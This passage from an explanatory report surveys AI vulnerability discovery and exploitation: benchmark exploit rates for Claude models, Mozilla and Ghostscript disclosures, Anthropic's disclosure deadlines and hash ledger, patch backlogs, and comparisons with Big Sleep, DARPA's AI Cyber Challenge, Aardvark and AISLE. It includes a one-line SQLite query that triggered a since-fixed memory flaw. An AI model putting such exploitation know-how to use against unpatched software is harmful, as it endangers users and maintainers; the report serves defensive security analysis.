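| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs, according to Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card. Each attempt started from one group of crashes, but the model could switch to a more promising bug, and it nearly always picked one of those two. Across the original test and a second version without those two bugs, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

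The benchmark is therefore good evidence that newer models can recognize and use an exploitable bug, but it doesn't show that most of the Firefox flaws were exploitable. Even Mythos Preview apparently could not exploit most of the flaws Opus 4.6 had found.

Two harder tests in May gave a broader picture. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Unlike the Firefox test, ExploitBench kept an important protection switched on, a barrier inside V8 around the memory that web pages use. Mythos Preview got past this barrier and could run any code inside the engine for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the standard harness. This is like taking over one browser tab, so a real attacker would still have to get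 past Chrome's outer sandbox.

The other test, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. With two hours per flaw and the protections off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. This test is more relevant to the 500 vulnerabilities announced in February, because most of them came from OSS-Fuzz projects. The results suggest that Opus 4.6 could have exploited a few of them but not the great majority.

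Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in both tests, but outside academics led the design of both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench researchers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. Epoch AI concluded from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending much more on looking for them.

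In September, Anthropic found a similar pattern when it compared three models on about 830 OSS-Fuzz entry points where it already knew a crash was possible. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found a flaw in roughly 80% of trials, but they gained full control of 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively. The rates of finding flaws may be similar partly because the remaining flaws are very hard to reach, but the models still clearly differed in their ability to exploit them.

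The March argument no longer holds for models like these. An attacker with unrestricted access to one could use it both to find vulnerabilities and to exploit them, including by building attacks from published patches. This risk was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview.

### What can Firefox tell us about smaller projects?

Opus 4.6 found new, serious flaws in one of the most carefully tested open-source programs, so it could very probably find such flaws in programs that have had less scrutiny. Mozilla likewise expected a "substantial backlog" of discoverable bugs in other widely used software. This makes the figure of 500 more believable, but Mozilla's ratings don't show how serious those 500 flaws were, because a browser is much more exposed to attackers than a library such as CGIF.

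Firefox is a much worse guide to how smaller projects will cope, because Mozilla has its own security team, years of experience with fuzzing and a way to send updates to hundreds of millions of users. After fixing Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla set up a system that runs many copies of a model at once, removes duplicate findings and passes the rest to its engineers. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens of additional vulnerabilities that its own experts found after the collaboration began.

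Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified, compared with 22 from the work with Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. The newer model accounts for some of the increase, but Mozilla had also greatly improved its harness by then and was counting individual bugs instead of CVEs.

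Over 100 people contributed code to fix these bugs, and Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

Mozilla could ask for unchecked crashes because it had people to sort them. A project with one or two volunteers could not have handled them. Even the original 112 reports might have taken the volunteers months, and 90 of those were not vulnerabilities. Mozilla has since become stricter with other researchers. To earn a reward, they must now provide a simple test case that reproduces the flaw, and Mozilla gives much lower priority to reports without credible evidence. Smaller projects can ask for the same evidence, but they still need someone to run the test cases and write the fixes.

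## What happened after the flaws were reported?

Anthropic has not said how many of the 500 flaws announced in February have been fixed, but it publishes totals for all the flaws its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. Maintainers were fixing more flaws each month than they had in the spring, but Anthropic was reporting new ones more than six times as fast.

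### One report from start to finish

Anthropic has published the full report and its dates for the six Ghostscript flaws that Trail of Bits reported in April 2026. These flaws show how the process usually works, though they are separate from the February Ghostscript flaw and Anthropic credits a later model with finding them.

Trail of Bits first checked the flaws by hand, rated all six high and prepared a patch for each. On 5 April, it sent Ghostscript's developers a private report. For each flaw, the report gave the line of code, an input file that triggers the error and the suggested patch. It also listed the commands for running the input in OSS-Fuzz's test setup, so a developer could apply a patch, rerun the input and check whether AddressSanitizer still reported an error. The firm explained that Claude had found the flaws and that human researchers had confirmed them, and offered to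 submit the patches in whatever way the project preferred.

Ghostscript's developers acknowledged the report the same day and released a patch on 21 May. Anthropic made the report public on 17 August. Many projects would also publish a security advisory or request a CVE, but Anthropic leaves that choice to the maintainers. Its November list of public CVEs includes none for Ghostscript.

The Ghostscript report was close to ideal, with working test cases and ready-made patches, but the fix still took more than six weeks to come out. CGIF's maintainer had fixed the February flaw in a day, but that flaw was one wrong formula in a small library. The Ghostscript patches changed four source files in a much larger program, and somebody had to check that they didn't break anything.

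### What the disclosure policy promises

Anthropic's disclosure rules are in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Anthropic had published them by 5 April, when Trail of Bits linked to them in the Ghostscript report. On 16 November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), arguing that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. The new deadlines apply only to reports it sends from 1 January 2027.

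| Situation | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Wait for a reply before contacting an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

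When the deadline passes, Anthropic may publish the flaw even if no patch exists. This pressures maintainers who would otherwise ignore the report and lets users protect themselves, but it also informs attackers. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven more if attackers are already using the flaw. If nobody answers the first report, Anthropic tries to reach the project through an outside coordinator and publishes when the time runs out.

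The 45-day wait gives people time to install the patch, because a detailed description would help attackers target anyone who hasn't. Anthropic can shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack. It can extend the wait if the patch is unusually hard to install or the software is unusually widespread.

Anthropic makes several broader exceptions. If the same mistake affects many projects, it aims to warn all of them before publishing. It can change a deadline if a fix is exceptionally complex or if something beyond its control happens. In November, it added that it would agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

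Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree. This had no effect on the deadline while every flaw got 90 days, but from January, a maintainer who lowers a flaw's rating from high to medium will normally get 45 days instead of 30. Maintainers have often rated Claude's findings lower than Claude did, so the rule could affect many reports.

In June, Garrity pointed out that two clauses of the policy seemed to contradict each other. Under one, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first". Under the other, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". If a maintainer released a patch on day 80, the first clause would let Anthropic publish that day, while the second would generally have it wait until day 125.

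The clauses are compatible if the first refers to a short notice and the second to the complete report, but Anthropic doesn't define the difference. In May, Anthropic said its policy follows the usual convention of publishing about 45 days after a patch if the patch arrives within the 90 days, which supports the longer wait. The revised policy keeps both clauses with new numbers, so Garrity's objection still applies.

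Anthropic has often published later than either clause requires. The Ghostscript report's 90 days ended on 4 July and its 45-day wait ended on 5 July, but Anthropic didn't publish it until six weeks later. When Garrity looked at the ledger in June, ten findings were past 90 days and still unpublished, and 168 more were due to reach 90 days within a month. Garrity called that month "the real test" of whether Anthropic would follow its own policy.

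In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still withholding some high- and critical-severity reports that were past the deadline, but it did not say how many. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports on its dashboard. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Withholding the reports protected people whose software had no patch. But if maintainers learn that Anthropic often lets a deadline pass, they will not hurry much to meet it.

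### How the hash ledger works

Anthropic can't safely publish the details of an unfixed flaw, but until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it has found one. Its partial solution is a public ledger of hashes.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a second text with the same hash.

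For each finding, Anthropic puts the details in a file with a standard layout, calculates the file's hash and lists the hash on a ledger with a date. After sending the report to the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings, the date of discovery and the status of the report. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of bug and publishes the file. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one on the ledger.

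If the hashes match, the file is the one Anthropic originally hashed. This stops Anthropic from waiting until somebody else announces a vulnerability and then claiming that an old entry described it. Anthropic also says it never removes a hash, so withdrawn findings stay in the ledger. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, more than the number of flaws Anthropic had reported, because it included withdrawn findings, duplicates and reports Anthropic had not yet sent.

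The hash protects only what is in the file, though, and that can be very little. The page for the Ghostscript report describes six flaws and gives a location for each. The sealed file contains the title of only one flaw, its type, two severity ratings and a few labels and dates. The fields for the description, location, reproduction steps and proof of concept are empty. Anthropic could rewrite most of the page without changing the hash, although Trail of Bits and Ghostscript's developers presumably have copies of the original.

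Anthropic takes the ledger's dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it calculated a hash or first added it to the ledger. Proving that a hash was public on a certain day therefore requires a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

A hash also can't show that a flaw is real or serious. If Claude misreads harmless code and calls it a critical vulnerability, Anthropic can still hash that report, and the hashes will match when it publishes the file. A fix from the maintainer, or a proof of concept that other people can run, is much better evidence.

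### Why had maintainers patched so few?

Anthropic opened its dashboard on 22 May 2026. The next day, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explained to readers of the oss-security mailing list that by "disclosed" Anthropic meant "reported to maintainers", not made public. Over the next five months, the numbers grew considerably:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
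| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by 3,491, while the number of patches grew by 532. The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

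These totals can't show what happened to the 500 flaws announced in February, because they cover all Claude models and Anthropic doesn't mark which flaws were in the original group.

Reports can be missing from the 12% counted as patched even if maintainers didn't reject them. Many of the reports were recent, and their deadlines had not passed. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the fix and may miss it. Other reports don't need a patch because they are wrong or describe a bug somebody else had already reported. These problems are a particular risk for the 3,225 flaws that no outside firm had checked.

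Recent reporting can't explain all the missing patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true number of unpatched flaws among them could be smaller, since Anthropic has withdrawn some findings and may have missed some fixes, but it is probably still in the hundreds.

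Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. In May, Anthropic counted 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Of the other 1,066 reports, they had patched 22, or 2%. Most of those less serious reports had not gone through an outside check, so some may not have needed a fix, and a busy maintainer could sensibly leave the rest for later.

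Anthropic also said in May that high- or critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that already had a patch, and 455 of the 530 did not. Bugs that are quick to fix enter the average first, so the typical time for all 530 is bound to be longer.

For comparison, Anthropic reported that companies using its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process. It gave no severity ratings for the 2,100, so many may have been minor. Still, the comparison suggests that patching is limited mostly by a shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code.

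Human review also delays findings before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that Claude had found over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, there were 37,966 candidates, but the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376.

Reporting confirmed flaws also takes time. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. That leaves up to 4,147 that maintainers may not have known about, though the real number is lower because some were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs it has not yet reported "due to capacity limitations".

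In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. Anthropic has since sped up, but the backlog has grown too. At its average rate between May and November, Anthropic would need more than four years to get through the remaining 33,000 or so candidates. This is an upper limit, because many of them will turn out to be duplicates or not worth reporting.

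### What maintainers asked for

In May, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had told it they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others asked for more reports, including ones nobody had checked. Anthropic said this was why it had sent the 1,129 unvetted reports.

Projects such as curl were already dealing with a flood of false AI-written reports. A maintainer facing that flood has to read any report from Anthropic along with the false ones, without knowing in advance which is which. Under its policy, Anthropic labels AI-generated reports and tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a large number to one project.

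OpenSSL had a better experience. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". He found Anthropic's reports, including raw output from the model, "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". A report with a working exploit was especially useful because an engineer could verify it immediately.

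This is strong praise from someone who receives the reports, but OpenSSL is unusual in having a company behind it and long experience with security reports. Another experienced project, curl, got much less use out of its five findings from Mythos Preview. Neither case shows how a lone volunteer would cope with 20 reports in a month, even if all 20 were correct.

In October, Anthropic launched a service called OSS Scanner to meet the demand for unchecked findings. Projects that sign up get regular scans, with results that no human has reviewed. They can tell Anthropic which parts of the code to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. This should prevent some of the disagreements that arise when Claude hasn't been given a project's rules. Unreviewed findings have no fixed publication deadline, and a project can pause the reports or leave the service.

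Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with permission, checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner, covering 48 projects. Anthropic reported that 85 met its standards for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was wrong. If later scans are as accurate, false reports will be a much smaller problem for these projects than duplicates. The results are weaker evidence about the accuracy of the scanner's severity ratings, which Anthropic admits can be too high.

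OSS Scanner does little for projects already overwhelmed. *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's guide for maintainers, says the service was built for projects that can keep up with confirmed high- and critical-severity reports and want to do more. Small projects with a backlog still depend on Anthropic's slower process, and from January their deadlines for new serious flaws will be much shorter.

### Who does the work, and who pays?

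Anthropic pays for much of the initial work. It runs the models and has hired the outside security firms, which often supply a patch too, as Trail of Bits did for Ghostscript. Anthropic has not published the total cost.

A suggested patch saves the maintainer time, but they still have to check it, prepare a release and perhaps an advisory, and answer users' questions if the update causes trouble.

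Duplicate discoveries waste some of this work. Anthropic reported the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had already fixed, and it has also sent maintainers duplicates of its own findings. As more companies search the same popular projects with similar models, maintainers will have to compare more reports with one another.

Most of Anthropic's financial support for open-source security has come as credits for using its models. When it launched Project Glasswing in April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations. Organizations in the programme could use the credits to scan their own software as well as open-source code.

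In August, Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund also consists of credits, which go to organizations that help maintainers secure their software. Recipients can use them to patch known flaws in popular projects, automate scanning and patching, or try to make software resistant to whole types of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants, so most projects would not benefit at first.

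Credits are useful to a group that already has engineers to direct the model and check its work, but they don't pay a volunteer to take a week off and review patches. The $4 million could. It comes to about $790 for each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, although Anthropic did not reserve the money for those flaws and the organizations that received it have much other work to do.

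Some of the other support more directly addresses the shortage of people. In May, Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. It has also supported Akrites and Gold Eagle, two efforts to coordinate vulnerability fixes. Eligible maintainers can get Claude Ultra, a paid subscription, free for six months. That may help them write and test fixes, but the reports are likely to keep coming after the six months end.

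In October, Anthropic announced a longer-term programme for defending infrastructure and open-source software. It wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). It also acknowledged that open-source developers were severely short of resources, and that the surge in AI bug-finding was making the shortages worse.

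## How does this compare with Google Big Sleep, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and OpenAI's Aardvark?

AI systems had been finding real bugs in widely used software for 18 months before Anthropic's announcement. In August 2024, a team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, found one in the database engine SQLite (DARPA, 2024). Google's Big Sleep found a more serious SQLite flaw about two months later. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's Aardvark and the small company AISLE had also found flaws that received CVEs. Anthropic's work stands out for the number of flaws the company claimed and for how little it had built to find them.

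### Big Sleep

Big Sleep began as Naptime, a system that Glazunov and Brand (2024) described while working at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. They joked that it might let them take naps while it did their jobs.

Naptime gave a language model four tools. A code browser let the model look up a function and see every place that used it. Python let it do calculations and build complicated inputs. A debugger let it run the target program with AddressSanitizer and pause it at any point. The last tool let it give up or report success, and a separate program checked whether any reported crash was real.

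Glazunov and Brand also found that restarting the model many times was more efficient than having it explore several ideas in one session. They tested Naptime on a set of buffer overflow puzzles, with ten attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 out of 1 when it could only read the code and answer, and 1.00 with Naptime.

Anthropic's bug hunt had much the same ingredients, except that Google built special tools for its model and Anthropic did not.

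In 2024, Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Naptime into Big Sleep and tried it on SQLite. They gave the agent recent code changes and asked it to look for related bugs that nobody had fixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). They chose this method in advance because they thought the models of the time did better with a concrete starting point. Claude later used a similar method in Ghostscript, but only after trying others.

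SQLite gives each column of a table a number, starting from 0, and uses -1 to mean the row number. One function didn't allow for the -1. It subtracted 1 and used the result, -2, as a position in a seven-item list, so it wrote to memory in front of the list. A single line could trigger the flaw:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it had reached an official release. Google then fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. This doesn't clearly show that Big Sleep is better than fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz could not have found the flaw because its test program left out the feature that contained it, and Google's team said its own fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep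 at finding vulnerabilities.

Google's Big Sleep team believed its discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The SQLite bug found in DARPA's contest was only a null pointer error.

That autumn, Google (2024) also reported 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, that it had found by combining the two approaches. Language models wrote or improved the test programs, and fuzzers ran them. By then, OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, or about 1,400 a year, so 500 flaws is not a huge number by the standards of ordinary fuzzing.

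In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, attackers already knew about it and were preparing to use it. That made it a zero-day in the sense many readers expect, unlike the flaws Anthropic announced.

Google Cloud credits the discovery to Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how they made it, so it is unclear how much of the work Big Sleep did.

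The following month, Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, announced a first batch of 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google said the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and that a human expert checked the reports before they were sent. Google withheld the details until fixes were available but published a list of the affected projects, whereas Anthropic named only three projects in February.

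### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and fix vulnerabilities with no human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, based partly on the organizers' data. Many of the researchers who wrote it are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

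The organizers planted flaws in real C and Java projects that had OSS-Fuzz test programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not simply reproduce answers from its training data. Some tasks covered a whole program, while others gave the system a recent change and required it to find any flaw the change had introduced.

Most of the systems found flaws in two ways. In one, a language model wrote Python scripts that produced good starting inputs for a fuzzer. In the other, the model identified suspicious code and tried to build an input that would make it fail. Teams often passed unsuccessful inputs to the fuzzer, because an input that almost worked might need only a small change.

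Once a system had an input that triggered a bug, a model wrote a patch, and the system rebuilt the program and tried the input again. Most systems also ran the project's own tests. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept only two, because a fix is more useful to developers.

Anthropic avoided elaborate harnesses like these. The winning system had eight different patching agents, and another team's had 53 components. Such systems break easily, and the second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through the competition. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

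DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports a large improvement over the semifinal a year earlier. The results combine the work of all the teams:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found along the way | 1 | 18 |

### Why planted flaws matter

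The teams in the final missed nine of the 63 flaws DARPA had planted, a miss rate of 14%. Nobody can calculate Claude's miss rate on a real library, because the total number of flaws is unknown. If Claude finds ten, the library may have had 11 or 200, so Claude may have missed 9% of them or 95%.

Later discoveries can show that a search missed vulnerabilities, but not how many. In September 2026, Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* linked to a newer AISLE post about six CVEs in curl. The company said it had found them after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

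DARPA's 14% miss rate is for seven systems combined, and each one missed more by itself. For instance, seven of the planted flaws were in Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, and the winning system failed every task for that library.

Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find, some deliberately so because the organizers wanted to test patching. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours on each test program that could reach a planted flaw, and it found 34 of the 63. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to the language models. Some of these required the system to compress data correctly or follow a strict file format. Neither the fuzzer nor any team found the remaining seven.

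Fuzzers had probably already found the easy flaws in most of the projects Anthropic searched, so Claude may have missed a much larger share of the remaining flaws than the teams missed in DARPA's contest.

Planted flaws are also useful for testing patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple patching agents an input that triggered each flaw. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. Newer models may do better, but these results support Anthropic's decision to have its researchers write the first patches by hand.

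### DARPA's real flaws and the cost of finding them

Counts of the real flaws found in the final differ. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them with patches. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27 and reports that outside engineers reproduced them all. However, some were not security problems under the projects' own rules, and some had disappeared because developers had since changed the code. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of them.

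DARPA also said that the teams spent about $152 per task, but this isn't the cost of finding a vulnerability. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof of concept, patch, verdict on a bug report or bundle of related results as a task. One flaw could therefore produce several tasks, and several teams could get credit for the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws. That figure includes the patches but not the engineers' work on the systems.

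The finalists have since used their systems on real software. By March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and DARPA had awarded them $830,000 for this work.

Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge final, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies using Claude might spend $50,000 to $75,000 before they realized it and learn very little from the bugs it found. Trail of Bits has its own system, though it also checks findings for Anthropic. The finalists' systems are free to download, but running them costs money, and most relied on commercial language models in the contest.

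### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025 as a tool for companies to run on their own code. *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent based on GPT-5 that reads code and runs tests but does not rely on fuzzing.

Aardvark first reads the whole project and writes a threat model, a description of what the software must protect and how it is meant to do so. It then checks each new code change against this model and searches the project's history for older flaws. It tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then writes a patch, Aardvark scans it, and a person decides whether to use it.

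The threat model helps Aardvark find flaws that a sanitizer can't detect. For example, a web page that shows a customer's invoice to anyone who requests it is a vulnerability only because invoices are supposed to be private, and Aardvark needs that information to identify the problem.

OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, a share called recall. But OpenAI didn't say how many flaws there were, how hard they were to find or how many false alarms Aardvark raised. A tool that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall but be useless. GPT-5's training data might also have included information about some of the known flaws. DARPA's 86% is more informative because outside researchers could study the individual flaws and test other tools on them.

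In March 2026, OpenAI renamed Aardvark to Codex Security and made it available to more customers. Users can now correct its threat model, and it can learn from their changes to its severity ratings. OpenAI reported that false positives had fallen by more than half during testing, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. It did not give the original rates, so the tool could still produce many false positives.

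Over 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million changes to its customers' code and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. The total is more than 20 times Anthropic's 500. But the tool rated the findings itself, and OpenAI didn't say how many a person had confirmed, so they are closer to Anthropic's candidates than to its validated flaws.

OpenAI has published far fewer results. It reported 14 CVEs, with "dual reporting on two", but listed 16 CVE numbers. The extra two may be flaws in OpenSSL that AISLE had also reported. Anthropic's February method would have missed several of the others, such as a way around two-factor login in Gogs, a program for hosting code.

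### AISLE and OpenSSL

AISLE, a small company, has concentrated much of its public work on OpenSSL, a heavily reviewed project. Fort counts 20 OpenSSL CVEs found by AISLE across three releases: three of the four in September 2025, all twelve in January 2026 and five of the seven in April. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also credits AISLE with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. Three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, so AI had found decades-old bugs before Anthropic's announcement.

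This claim is much smaller than Anthropic's but much easier to check, because OpenSSL's maintainers published each flaw with its severity and the names of its finders. They used AISLE's patches for ten of the 20 flaws. They rated all five April flaws low and one of the January flaws high.

AISLE was not always the only finder. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits CVE-2025-11187 to two AISLE researchers and one from another company, Metadust. OpenAI also lists the flaw, but OpenSSL's entry doesn't mention OpenAI.

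Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. His main example is CVE-2026-28386, the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE reported 63 days before Anthropic did. It was the only OpenSSL flaw among the 40 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic and its partners in April.

Fort admits one shared discovery can't prove much. AISLE had been studying OpenSSL since mid-2025, while Anthropic was searching many projects at once, so AISLE may have looked there first. A fair test would give both systems the same code and budget.

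### Why the totals can't rank them

The five efforts differ in almost everything that affects a count:

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Big Sleep | DARPA final | Aardvark / Codex Security | AISLE on OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom harness | No, but used OSS-Fuzz test programs | Yes | Yes, one per team | Yes | Yes |
| Type of flaw | Memory corruption | Mostly memory corruption | Memory and logic flaws | Memory and logic flaws | Mostly memory errors |
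| Who validated | Sanitizer, Claude and researchers | The agent and a human expert | Contest organizers | Sandbox where possible, then the user | OpenSSL's maintainers |
| Public list | Three examples | Yes, some details delayed | Yes, for planted flaws | CVEs only | Yes |
| Patches | By researchers at first | By SQLite's developers for the 2024 flaw | 43 of 63 planted flaws | Suggested by Codex | Ten used by OpenSSL |
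| Cost | Not published | Not published | $359,000 | Not published | Not published |
| Miss rate | Unknown | Unknown | 14% for all teams together | 8% in OpenAI's own test | Unknown |

Organizations also count flaws by different rules, so the same set of bugs could count as one or as more than a hundred. In DARPA's final, five of the planted flaws were the same mistake on different lines of one function, and the organizers counted all five. Mozilla once put 154 bugs under a single CVE.

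Counting only severe vulnerabilities wouldn't make the projects' results comparable, because severity ratings can differ for the same flaw. OpenSSL rated CVE-2026-28386 low because an attacker could exploit it only in unusual conditions, but its score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 9.1 out of 10, which is critical. One organization could list the flaw among its most serious discoveries when another would leave it out.

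The totals also depend on where people looked and how much they spent. A new flaw in OpenSSL is much harder to find than one in a neglected library, but each adds one to the total. A company can raise its total just by running its model for longer. DARPA's contest came closest to a fair comparison because every team had the same code and budget, but the ranking still depended heavily on whose system kept running.

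### What was new in February?

Most of Anthropic's method had been used before. Google had given a language model a debugger, a sanitizer and repeated attempts, and Big Sleep had used old code changes to find new flaws. Finalists in DARPA's challenge had used language models with OSS-Fuzz test programs, as Anthropic later did.

If Anthropic's count is roughly right, its batch was much larger than earlier ones. The largest AI-found batch described here from before February had 27 flaws, and Anthropic claimed more than 500. Even if only 300 of those were high-severity, that would still be more than ten times as many.

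Finding so many vulnerabilities with so little preparation was also new. DARPA's finalists had up to two years to build their systems, while Anthropic used a general-purpose model, a short prompt and ordinary tools. Anyone with access to the model could now start a similar search using the public OSS-Fuzz test programs, without first building a system like the finalists', but they would still need skilled people to check the results.

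## Must defenders now patch faster?

Carlini and colleagues ended their February post by warning that language models "may soon exceed the speed and scale of even expert human researchers" and that the usual 90-day disclosure windows "may not hold up" against so many bugs found so quickly. They did not propose a new deadline. Disclosure windows concern how long a finder should keep a flaw private, which is a separate matter from how quickly people install updates. Anthropic addressed the speed of updates in June, after testing how fast its models could turn a patch into an attack.

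For the warning to come true, attackers need models roughly as good as the defenders'. They must also find the same flaws before maintainers fix them, or study each fix to learn what was wrong, and then attack before users install the update. The evidence is strongest on how quickly a model can identify a flaw from its fix, and much weaker on how often attackers find the same flaws independently.

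### Do attackers have similar tools?

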